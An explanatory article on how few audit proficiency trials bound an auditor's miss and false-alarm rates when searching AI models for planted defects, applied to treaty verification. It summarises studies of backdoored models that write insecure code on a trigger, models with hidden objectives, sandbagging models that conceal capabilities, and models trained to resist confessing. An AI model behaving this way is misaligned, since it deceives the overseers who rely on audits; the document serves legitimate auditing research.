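# Statistical Confidence from Small Numbers of AI Audit Proficiency Trials

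## What an audit proficiency trial measures

An audit proficiency trial tests how well an auditor, which may be a person, team or AI agent, can tell whether an AI model has a defect. The organiser trains a known defect into some models, leaves the others unchanged, gives the auditor the whole set without labels, and compares the auditor's reports with the answer key.

Suppose an auditor examines five models with planted defects and finds the defect in all five. A state that must rely on this auditor's reports about the models of a rival it does not trust asks how often the auditor would miss a defect. The miss rate could be as high as 45%, as the next section shows, because a much worse auditor could also have found all five by luck.

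A few terms recur throughout. A *planted-defect model* is a model that somebody has deliberately trained to have a known flaw; researchers often call it a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice of biology. A *clean model* has no planted defect, and its place in the set is to show whether the auditor raises false alarms. *Test model* covers both kinds. A *trial* is one auditor's examination of one test model, scored right or wrong, so five test models before one auditor make five trials. Each trial ends in one of four ways:

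| | Auditor reports a defect | Auditor reports no defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted-defect model** | Detection | Miss |
| **Clean model** | False alarm | Correct clearance |

The *miss rate* is the long-run share of defective models that the auditor fails to flag, or one minus the detection rate. The *false-alarm rate* is the long-run share of clean models that the auditor wrongly flags. Each rate comes from its own row of the table. In the opening case, the upper row holds five detections and no misses, and the lower row is empty. An auditor who reported every model as defective without examining any would have produced the same table.

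### What counts as a detection

The organisers of a trial must decide which reports count as detections. Under the loosest rule, the auditor need only report that something is wrong with the model. A stricter rule requires the auditor to name the defect. Some organisers use an intermediate rule, under which the auditor submits several guesses and is credited with a detection if any of them is right.

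The choice can move both rates a long way. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a small language model to write insecure code when its prompt suggested that it was working alongside other AI agents, and secure code otherwise. They then showed an AI auditor 36 unlabelled samples of the model's output, in ten separate runs, and repeated the procedure with an unmodified model as the clean control. They scored the runs under two rules:

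| Rule for a detection | Planted-defect model, 10 runs | Clean model, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor reports a hidden policy | 10 | 9 |
| Auditor names the right trigger | 9 | 0 |

With a flag as the rule, the auditor missed nothing but raised a false alarm nine times in ten, whereas with naming as the rule, it missed once and raised no false alarms. The experiment covers only one model of each kind, and Wang and Mannby present it as a proof of concept, but it clearly shows the rule's effect.

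The lower right-hand zero does not count the nine of ten runs on the clean model in which the auditor reported a hidden policy but did not name the trigger that the researchers had planted in the other model. An organiser with the answer key can discard those nine reports, but a rival reading a report on an unknown model has no key. To that reader, a confident description of a defect that does not exist is a false alarm like any other. A trial that uses a naming rule therefore also needs a rule for clean models, under which any defect the auditor asserts, however specific, should count against it.

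Allowing several guesses also raises an auditor's score. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with planted defects, built around 14 hidden behaviours such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI auditor investigates a model and submits ten predictions, and a second language model judges whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. How much the extra guesses help depends on the number of possible answers. For example, an auditor who knew the 14 behaviours and picked blindly among them would be right 7% of the time with one guess and 71% of the time with ten different guesses, without doing any auditing. The AuditBench agent's scores are less suspect because it has the much harder task of coming up with hypotheses from a large space of possibilities. Still, ten guesses can never score lower than one, and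 a rival who received ten candidate defects would have at least nine false leads to investigate if the model had a single flaw.

Requiring auditors to name the planted behavior can also lead to disputes over the correct name. One AuditBench model becomes steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Auditing agents read summaries that explicitly described this change but mistook it for sycophancy, so they scored a miss. Under a flagging rule, the same report would have counted as a detection. Test models can also inherit quirks from the ordinary model they were built from, so an auditor may report a real problem that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that this complicates the scoring.

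Some organisers have asked auditors for much more than a name. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model that the scoring system used to train chatbots had 52 errors, all of them fictional. One was giving higher marks to recipes with chocolate in them, even where it does not belong. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it came to exploit the other five without being trained to. An audit report passed only if it gave the correct root cause and listed more than 90% of the 52. Three of the four teams passed. The fourth never found the cause and listed fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It had plainly noticed that the model was odd, so all four would have passed if they had only needed to flag the model. But a flag would have been little evidence of skill, because the instructions told the teams to look for concerning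 behaviour and there was no clean model in the set.

When auditors report a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, the rule also needs a cut-off. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise on "sandbagging", in which a model conceals what it can do. To win outright, the auditing team had to put at least 90% credence on every sandbagging model and at most 50% on every clean one, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee found legible. At the end of the final game, the team had put 49% on one of the sandbagging models and 49% on one of the clean ones. No cut-off classifies both of these models correctly, because they received the same credence. A 50% cut-off clears both and misses the sandbagger, while a 45% cut-off catches the sandbagger but wrongly accuses the clean model.

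A detection rate is therefore nearly meaningless without the rule for what counts as a detection, and the organiser should fix that rule before the auditor starts work. The right rule for a rival depends on what a report leads to. Flagging may be enough if it only triggers a closer inspection, but if it leads to a public accusation of cheating, the auditor should be able to name the defect and show the evidence.

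### The score, the rate and the real models

A trial score, such as five out of five, counts how many defective models the auditor found in that trial. The miss rate is the share of defective models the auditor would miss over a very long run of similar models, and nobody observes it directly. An auditor who misses one defective model in five will still get a perfect score on a set of five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

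The long-run rate also depends on the conditions the auditor works under. In the game that Marks and colleagues ran, the three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model prompts and read the replies. In AuditBench, the same AI agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% when it also had a tool that generated varied text for the model to complete. The rate measured in trials would not apply to treaty inspections that gave inspectors less access or less time.

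A rival cares about the flaws in real models, which a state has hidden or which arose by accident, and the trials sample those only if the planted defects resemble them. How easily auditors find a defect depends heavily on how the organiser planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours by several methods. Averaged over auditing tools, their agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the tougher of two kinds of training against confession.

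It is unclear whether planted defects are easier or harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training of this sort leaves clear traces, which would make planted defects easier to find. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a case that points the other way. They re-examined 19 models with planted defects using the "logit lens", a tool that reads a model's half-formed predictions from its inner layers. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Crude training had damaged some of the models, and defects in the damaged models tended to be harder for the tool to detect.

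Applying trial results to real models requires assuming that the planted defects are about as hard to find as real ones.

### Why the numbers stay small

Given how little five trials establish, the obvious remedy is to run a few hundred. Three things stand in the way.

Planted-defect models take work to build and more work to validate. In the sandbagging exercise, the builders had to prove that each sandbagging model was holding back, by showing that it scored at least ten percentage points higher on some task when given a secret password. Clean models could score no more than five points below the models they came from, because with a larger drop nobody could tell lost ability from concealed ability. Two of the three clean models exceeded that limit on a hacking task, so the builders had to leave those pairings out. Wang and colleagues would also check general knowledge, the quality of ordinary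 conversation and whether the model's reasoning still reads naturally.

The audits take days of skilled labour. Taylor and colleagues allowed their auditing team 160 person-hours for the first phase of the final game and 80 for the second, all on the same five models.

People who have learned a test model's secret can't be tested on that model again. AI auditors partly avoid this problem because an agent can be restarted with no memory of earlier runs. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. But 16 runs on one model provide less evidence than one run on each of 16 models, because a defect that the agent's habits make easy to find will be easy in every run.

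Published exercises with human auditors involve a handful of models. Taylor and colleagues used ten models, including those in a practice round, and a single auditing team. They state that they cannot estimate detection rates from so few.

### Auditors in late 2026

Outside evaluators now work inside some of the leading AI laboratories. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need, among other things, expertise in assessing such models. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar work with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, under agreed limits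 on access, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Such access gives auditors more to examine, but it doesn't show how often they miss problems that are there.

An Illinois act of 2026 requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent third party to audit them every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), which is a different task from searching a model for a hidden defect.

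No international body certifies AI auditors, and the field has not yet settled much more basic matters. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings.

By contrast, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, keeps a list of laboratories that may analyse samples on its behalf. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory must meet accredited quality standards and keep passing the organisation's proficiency tests to join the list and stay on it. The tests follow an international standard for proficiency testing. A laboratory that fails one can have its designation suspended or withdrawn, after which it receives no authentic samples.

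## How a few trials bound the miss rate

A mediocre auditor could detect five defects out of five by luck, but an auditor who misses nine defects in ten would do so only once in 100,000 attempts. A rival can therefore rule out the worst miss rates with very few trials. Ruling out lower miss rates takes more trials.

### The binomial model

The usual calculation treats each trial as the toss of a weighted coin. On every planted-defect model, the auditor misses the defect with the same probability *m*, which is the miss rate, and finds it with probability 1 − *m*. If the auditor examines *n* such models, the chance of exactly *x* misses is

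C(n, x) · mˣ · (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) counts the ways of choosing which *x* of the *n* trials are the misses. Statisticians call this the binomial distribution. With five trials and a miss rate of 20%, it gives a 33% chance of no misses, a 41% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more.

Only models with planted defects count towards *n*. A set of ten test models, half of them clean, provides five trials of the miss rate. The same arithmetic, applied to the five clean models, gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

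The formula assumes that the miss rate is constant across trials and that the outcomes are independent, so a miss on one model does not make a miss on another more likely. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same assumptions about machines that search for hidden contraband. It warns that the calculation may be meaningless if the chance of detection changes during the test.

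Some testers can make their trials independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying software agents that have learned by trial and error, resets its simulator before every run and draws new starting conditions and disturbances at random. The organiser of an audit trial has less control, because one team may build several test models from the same base model by the same recipe. An auditor who misses one of them may well miss the others, and the binomial formula then gives upper limits on the miss rate that are too low.

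### After a perfect score

The chances of independent events multiply, so the chance that an auditor with miss rate *m* finds the defect in all *n* models is (1 − m)ⁿ. With five models, that chance is 59% if the miss rate is 10%, 17% if it is 30%, and 3% if it is 50%.

At some point luck stops being a believable explanation for the perfect score. By convention that point is a 5% chance, and the miss rate that corresponds to it comes from a short calculation:

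(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − m = 0.05^(1/n)

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of *m* is the upper bound at 95% confidence. For five trials, the fifth root of 0.05 is 0.549, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.549, or about 45%. An auditor with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

The second column below comes from this formula, and the third from a shortcut:

| Trials, with no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate | Shortcut: 3/n |
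|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |

A shortcut called the "rule of three" puts the upper bound at roughly 3/n. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n · ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05), which is about −3, and ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small. The shortcut always gives a higher bound than the exact calculation, and the bound is much too high when there are only a handful of trials.

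Medicine has used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations with no deaths or complications. Drug regulators recommend it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can suggest a higher frequency for an unobserved side effect than the real one. It can overstate an auditor's miss rate in the same way, since after five trials the upper bound is at least 45%, however good the auditor is.

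Researchers already apply the exact formula to AI evaluation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for such evaluations, recorded no false admissions among 20 components in a control group, which gave an upper bound of 13.9%. This was within the 20% tolerance the researchers had set beforehand. They claimed only that the false admission rate was below this bound under the conditions they sampled, not that the evaluator never makes false admissions.

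An organiser who starts with a ceiling and wants to know how many trials it takes can solve the same equation for *n*:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m), rounded up

For a ceiling of 10%, the division gives 28.4, so the trial needs 29 models. With 28, an auditor whose true miss rate was 10% would still get a perfect score 5.2% of the time. The formula gives these numbers for other ceilings:

| Ceiling on the miss rate (95% confidence) | Trials needed, with no misses |
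|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Gilliam and colleagues generalize the formula to any confidence level by replacing 0.05 with one minus that level. They observe that the number of trials grows much faster as the required detection rate approaches 100% than as the confidence level does. For example, a 10% ceiling on the miss rate requires 29 trials when the tolerated chance of a lucky pass is 5%. Cutting that chance to 1% raises the number to 44, while cutting the ceiling by the same factor, to 2%, raises it to 149.

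A lower confidence level requires fewer trials. In a table that Gilliam and colleagues calculated at 68% confidence, 11 flawless trials are enough for the 10% ceiling. An accreditation body could therefore advertise a 10% ceiling after either 11 or 29 trials, and a rival who didn't know the confidence level couldn't tell how many it had run.

### When the auditor misses some

Even excellent auditors will sometimes miss a defect, and an organiser can allow for this by running more trials. The condition is then that an auditor at the ceiling should have no more than a 5% chance of making the permitted number of misses or fewer. For a 10% ceiling, the binomial formula gives:

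| Misses permitted | Trials needed | Permitted misses as a share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0% |
| 1 | 46 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 61 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 76 | 3.9% |

Supporting a 10% ceiling on the miss rate requires 15 to 17 more trials for each extra miss. Even with 76 trials, the auditor has to miss fewer than 4% of the defects, because an auditor whose true miss rate is above 10% could miss fewer than 10% in the trials by luck.

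The organiser must choose a row before the trials begin. Suppose the organiser plans 29 trials with no misses allowed, the auditor misses one, and the organiser then adds 17 trials to reach the "46 with one miss" row. An auditor with a true miss rate of 10% has a 4.7% chance of passing at the first attempt and a further 2.5% chance of passing after the extension. The total is 7.2%, so the claim of 95% confidence is false, although each row is correct on its own. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the zero-miss formula to audit detectors of AI-written text, also notes that a tester who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a different, sequential method.

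A single result also supports several ceilings at different levels of confidence. Gilliam and colleagues take an instrument that was right 29 times out of 30. In terms of misses, their figures are:

- below 5%, with 44% confidence
- below 10%, with 81% confidence
- below 15%, with 95% confidence

All three statements are correct. Catching all 30 would have put the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at 9.5%, so the one miss raised it by about half. Such jumps are normal in small samples. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled a language model's replies to one prompt and found that the bounds on its rate of harmful replies moved abruptly when harmful replies appeared.

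### The Clopper-Pearson interval

The ceilings so far are all special cases of a method that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. The method takes every possible miss rate in turn and asks whether the auditor's score would be surprisingly good for somebody with that rate. Suppose that an auditor misses one defect in 20 trials. The binomial formula gives the chance of doing at least that well:

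| Candidate miss rate | Chance of at most one miss in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 6.9% |
| 21.6% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 2.4% |

The method rejects any candidate for which the chance is below 5%. Everything from zero to 21.6% survives, so 21.6% is the upper bound. Statisticians describe this as inverting a test, because it turns a procedure for rejecting one rate into a range of rates that the data do not reject. In symbols, after *x* misses in *n* trials, the upper bound *U* is the solution of

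Σ C(n, k) · Uᵏ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x

If there are no misses, the sum has only one term, (1 − U)ⁿ, and the equation becomes the zero-miss formula. Otherwise a computer has to solve the equation, and most statistical packages include the method.

Many statistical packages report a two-sided interval, which has a floor as well as a ceiling. To keep the total error at 5%, it allows 2.5% at each end, which raises the ceiling. After five detections in five trials, the ceiling on the miss rate is 45% in the one-sided version and 52% in the two-sided version. Lowering the ceiling to 10% takes 29 trials without a miss in the one-sided version and 36 in the two-sided version. A rival who fears only that the auditor misses too much doesn't need a floor, so the one-sided version is the natural choice, but published figures use both versions. Nazeri and colleagues, for example,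 use the two-sided version even when they have seen no harmful replies, so their ceilings are higher than the one-sided formula would give for the same data.

### Narrower intervals and their price

The Clopper-Pearson method is attractive because it guarantees a minimum *coverage*, the share of repeated sets of trials in which the calculated range contains the true rate. At a nominal 95%, coverage is at least 95% whatever the auditor's true miss rate. It is usually higher, because misses come in whole numbers and the method can seldom make the error rate exactly 5%. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, examined upper bounds from 20 trials at a nominal 97.5% and found that coverage was commonly above 98.5% and sometimes above 99.5%. This surplus makes the ceilings higher than they need to be, and statisticians have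 proposed several ways to lower them.

The method in introductory textbooks uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, to put a margin of 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the observed miss rate *p*, where *n* is the number of trials. After a perfect score, *p* is zero, so the margin is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This would imply that the auditor never misses, whether the score was five out of five or one out of one.

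Wilson's interval, from 1927, fixes this by calculating the margin of error from each candidate miss rate instead of the observed one. After no misses, its one-sided upper bound is z²/(n + z²), where *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

Bayesian intervals start from a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs about the miss rate before the trials, and update it with the results. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After a perfect score on n trials, it gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is the Clopper-Pearson bound for an auditor who passed one more trial. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, and its upper bounds after a perfect score are even lower.

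Garthwaite and colleagues tabulated the one-sided 95% upper bounds that these methods give when there are no misses:

| Trials | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian (Jeffreys prior) | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 25.3% | 20.8% | 0% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 11.9% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 0% |

It is still unsettled which of these methods suits AI evaluation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods by simulation. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical basis of the normal method.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They then calculated intervals by each method and counted how often the true rate fell inside.

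Even with 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with fewer questions. On a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, some of its intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the possible range of 0% to 100%. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed data, also fell short of its nominal coverage. Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals came close to theirs at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide in practice.

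Bowyer and colleagues' case against the normal method is decisive for audit trials, where perfect scores on small sets are common, but their case against Clopper-Pearson is weaker here. Their main simulation averages coverage over success rates from 0% to 100%, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior is bound to do well on average when the true rates come from that same uniform distribution. They found broadly the same pattern in further simulations with other distributions and with success rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. But a rival relies on one auditor, whose miss rate may be one at which the Bayesian interval's coverage dips.

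Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, found that the dips in coverage usually occur near 0% and 100%. An auditor good enough for a treaty would have a miss rate near 0%. With 250 observations and true rates between 1% and 99%, the coverage of nominal 95% two-sided intervals fell as low as about 88% for the Jeffreys method and 93% for Wilson's.

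The effect on a pass is easy to calculate. Take an auditor with a true miss rate of 10% and a rival who insists on a ceiling below 10%:

| Method | Flawless trials | Upper bound | Chance that this auditor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 29 | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Wilson | 25 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Bayesian (Jeffreys prior) | 18 | 9.99% | 15.0% |

Wilson's method needs four fewer test models and the Jeffreys method eleven fewer, but with either one this auditor would pass more than 5% of the time. A state that benefits from a lenient auditor would accept that trade-off, but its rival has good reason to refuse it. According to Thulin, some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) prefers Wilson's interval for most purposes but recommends the exact Clopper-Pearson interval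 where caution is essential.

The Clopper-Pearson bound's coverage is guaranteed only if the trials are binomial. Thulin notes that when a statistical model describes reality imperfectly, even guaranteed coverage is only approximate, and this may well be the case for audit trials with related test models. A narrower interval would not fix that problem and would add a second source of overconfidence, so the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the safer default for a treaty.

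### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level describes how the method performs over many uses. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that coverage is meaningful only for a series of intervals, not for a single one. If an accreditation body ran trials for many years and calculated a ceiling each time, at least 95% of its ceilings would be at or above the true miss rate.

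The 95% confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct ceiling, not the chance that a particular auditor's miss rate is below its ceiling, although Gilliam and colleagues allow something close to the second reading as a "loose" interpretation. Suppose that 1,000 auditors each enter a trial with 29 planted-defect models, and that every auditor has a true miss rate of 10%. About 47 will get a perfect score by luck and receive a ceiling of 9.8%, which is wrong for all of them. The other 953 or so will miss at least one defect and receive ceilings of 15% or more, which are correct, so the method is still right about 95% of the time.

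Now suppose instead that all 1,000 auditors have a true miss rate of 1%. About 747 get a perfect score, and all of their ceilings are correct. Their certificates are identical to those in the previous case. How likely a certified auditor is to deserve the certificate depends on the miss rates of the auditors who entered, and a rival has to judge those rates from information outside the trial.

The 45% ceiling is a pessimistic figure for an auditor who has just found five defects out of five, not a best guess. An auditor with a miss rate of 13% would achieve that result about half the time. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. For instance, a state that used 45% to predict how many violations would escape detection might abandon a useful inspection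 scheme.

### Very low ceilings

A determined organiser can run enough trials to put a ceiling of 10% or 20% on the miss rate, but a ceiling of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a miss. The study of AI-text detectors gives the same number for false alerts, but each of those trials needs only one document written by a person, while an audit trial needs a model that somebody has to build, validate and have examined.

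Gilliam and colleagues concluded in 2009 that the number of tests can become impossibly large if a standard demands a detection rate or confidence level too close to 100%. They said anyone who needs such a standard should look for a method other than pass-fail testing.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion about tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. A ceiling of 1% on the harm rate requires 299 requests, all refused, so AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to support one. If a model refused all 520, the ceiling would be 0.57%, still well above 0.1%. Kaur argues that for sufficiently rare harms, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and either find other kinds of evidence or make each test more discriminating. In one of Kaur's examples, a testing campaign succeeds against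 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 harmless replies on an ordinary benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

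## False alarms and the need for clean models

An auditor who flags every model without examining any would detect 299 out of 299 planted defects, giving an upper confidence bound of 1% on the miss rate. A detection rate therefore does not demonstrate proficiency without a false-alarm rate, which can only be measured on clean models.

### A threshold on suspicion

Few auditors would flag everything, but all of them must decide how much suspicion justifies a report. Suppose that an auditor examines ten planted-defect models and ten clean ones and gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 100. These scores are invented for illustration:

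- planted-defect models: 95, 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 60, 55, 45, 30
- clean models: 65, 50, 40, 35, 25, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5

The number of errors depends on where the auditor draws the line:

| Auditor flags models that score | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more (strict) | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 40 or more (loose) | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0 or more (flags everything) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

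Every row uses the same evidence, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and the auditor needs better evidence to reduce both. *False Positives*, a guide to the statistics of inspecting parts for cracks, explains the same tradeoff.

Researchers often summarise performance across all possible thresholds in one number, the "area under the curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defective model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Here it is 0.92, and guessing would give 0.5. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that held contests in detecting hidden triggers in AI models. The programme adopted this area as its main score because an earlier measure had led teams to spend their time adjusting the confidence levels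 their detectors reported.

The area is a sensible way to rank detectors, but it is of little use to a rival, who will receive yes-or-no reports made at one threshold. The auditor in the example has an area of 0.92 whether its threshold gives a miss rate of 10% or 40%. The auditor should therefore use the same threshold in real inspections as in the trial, but a trial's scoring rules can shift the threshold. Taylor and colleagues think their auditing team probably exaggerated its suspicions to reach the credence needed to win.

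Aerospace inspectors face the same trade-off. Koshti's *Assessing risk due to small sample size in probability of detection analysis* requires a threshold low enough to catch 90% of flaws, with 95% confidence, and high enough to keep false calls below a limit such as 1%. In Koshti's example, six flaws give signals averaging 33 units while sound metal averages less than 3, so a threshold of about 27 easily satisfies both requirements. AI auditors seldom have such a wide gap. When the suspicion scores of clean and defective models overlap, there may be no threshold that keeps both misses and false alarms within their limits, in which case the auditor should fail.

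### Who bears each error

A miss hurts the state that relies on the audit, because the other side's violation goes unnoticed. A false alarm hurts the audited state, which must answer an untrue accusation of cheating, perhaps by opening more of its models to inspectors. The relying state would therefore prefer an auditor that reports violations on weaker evidence, and the audited state one that requires stronger evidence. Neither has reason to accept the other's choice, so they must agree on a maximum rate for each kind of error. This should be easier under a reciprocal treaty, where every state is both audited and dependent on audits. The relying state also has some interest in limiting false alarms, since after several, the audited state could plausibly dismiss a correct report as another false alarm.

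The ceilings on the false-alarm rate and the miss rate need not be equal. Gilliam and colleagues note that the false-alarm rate of contraband detectors often has to be lower than their miss rate, or the alarms would disrupt trade. The case for a low false-alarm ceiling is stronger when defects are rare. In an example from *False Positives*, 30 of 10,000 parts are defective, and an inspection correctly classifies 90% of the defective parts and 90% of the sound ones. The inspection flags 27 defective parts and 997 sound ones, so fewer than 3% of its alarms are real.

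### How many clean models

The zero-miss formula also applies to clean models. An auditor must test 59 of them without a false alarm to put a 5% ceiling on the false-alarm rate, and 299 for a 1% ceiling. Testing only two without a false alarm gives a ceiling of 78%. If one false alarm is allowed, the 5% ceiling requires 93 clean models. Laboratories that test for chemical weapons, however, fail after one false positive.

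Metal inspectors can collect this evidence easily, because every flaw has sound metal around it. Koshti's example includes six flaws and 1,200 readings from sound metal. An AI auditor has to examine a whole model to produce one clean trial.

### Both ceilings at once

Suppose the two states agree on a maximum miss rate of 10% and a maximum false-alarm rate of 5%. To show with 95% confidence that each rate is below its limit, the trial needs 29 models with planted defects and 59 clean ones, or 88 in all, and the auditor must get every one right.

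However, the 95% confidence applies to each ceiling separately. An auditor with a true miss rate of exactly 10% and a true false-alarm rate of exactly 5% has a 4.7% chance of finding all 29 defects and a 4.8% chance of clearing all 59 clean models. Either result would produce a ceiling that is too low, and the chance of at least one is 9.3%. An accreditation body that published both ceilings could therefore be wrong about at least one of them nearly twice as often as "95% confidence" suggests.

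The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction. It rests on the fact that the chance of at least one of two errors is never more than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at 5%, the organiser allows 2.5% for each ceiling, which means calculating each at 97.5% confidence:

planted-defect models: ln(0.025) / ln(0.90) = 35.01, rounded up to 36

clean models: ln(0.025) / ln(0.95) = 71.9, rounded up to 72

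The total rises from 88 to 108 models. For the same auditor, the chance that at least one ceiling is wrong falls from 9.3% to 4.7%. The correction works whether or not the two errors are related. Dividing the 5% unevenly can save two models (39 planted-defect and 67 clean would also be enough), but an even split is easier for two states that distrust each other to agree on.

If the accreditation body announces only a pass or a fail, and a pass requires a perfect score on both groups, 88 models are enough. An auditor who misses more than 10% of defects has less than a 5% chance of finding all 29, however well the auditor does on the clean models. The same reasoning applies to the false-alarm ceiling. The body needs the extra 20 models when it publishes both ceilings after every trial, including trials in which the auditor makes mistakes, and wants both to be right at least 95% of the time.

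### Keeping the mix secret

All these calculations assume that the auditor judges each model on its own evidence. An auditor who knows that 36 of the 108 models are defective can do better by elimination. After confidently clearing 72, the auditor can flag the other 36 without examining them. This wouldn't work in a real inspection, because nobody tells the inspectors how many of a state's models are defective.

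Knowing the mix also makes the trials dependent. If the auditor knows that 36 models are defective and flags exactly 36, each clean model flagged leaves a defective one unflagged, so misses always equal false alarms. The effect is easiest to see with two models. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) gave auditors pairs of similar models and asked them to identify which model in each pair had learned a hidden harmful behaviour. A random guess is right half the time, and a wrong choice is both a miss and a false alarm. Each pair therefore supplies only one trial, which is fine for comparing auditing methods but would be a problem for calculating the ceilings above.

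Comparing models can help the auditor in a similar way. Taylor and colleagues did not let their auditing team use arguments that compared the untrusted models with one another, because they wanted to simulate the audit of a single model and the test models might share artificial similarities. They also withheld the results of the final game's first phase until the second was over, because the team examined the same five models in both.

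An organiser could deliver the models one at a time, in random order, and collect a final verdict on each before sending the next. If the required numbers are public, the organiser should also add a random number of extra models of both kinds and score all of them. Otherwise an auditor who kept count could work out the last few answers.

Even if the share of defective models is kept secret, the auditor will still have expectations about it. An auditor who assumes that a third of the test models are defective may flag models more readily than in a real inspection, where defects could be much rarer. The trial would then underestimate the miss rate in real inspections and overestimate the false-alarm rate.

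### What makes a model clean

Clean models can have odd habits from ordinary training, and the training that plants a defect can add more. Wang and colleagues compare two models with a planted rule for deciding on car purchases. Both follow the rule about equally often, but one was trained to answer with a single "yes" or "no" and gives no reasons when asked to explain. Among clean models that converse normally, an auditor could pick out this model without learning anything about the planted rule.

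Clean models should therefore go through comparable training with harmless content. Taylor and colleagues trained one clean model to overuse double negatives and another to switch languages while reasoning, partly so that the auditing team could not win by detecting that a model had been altered. The team flagged no clean models in a practice round without such distractions, but flagged all three in the first phase of the final game.

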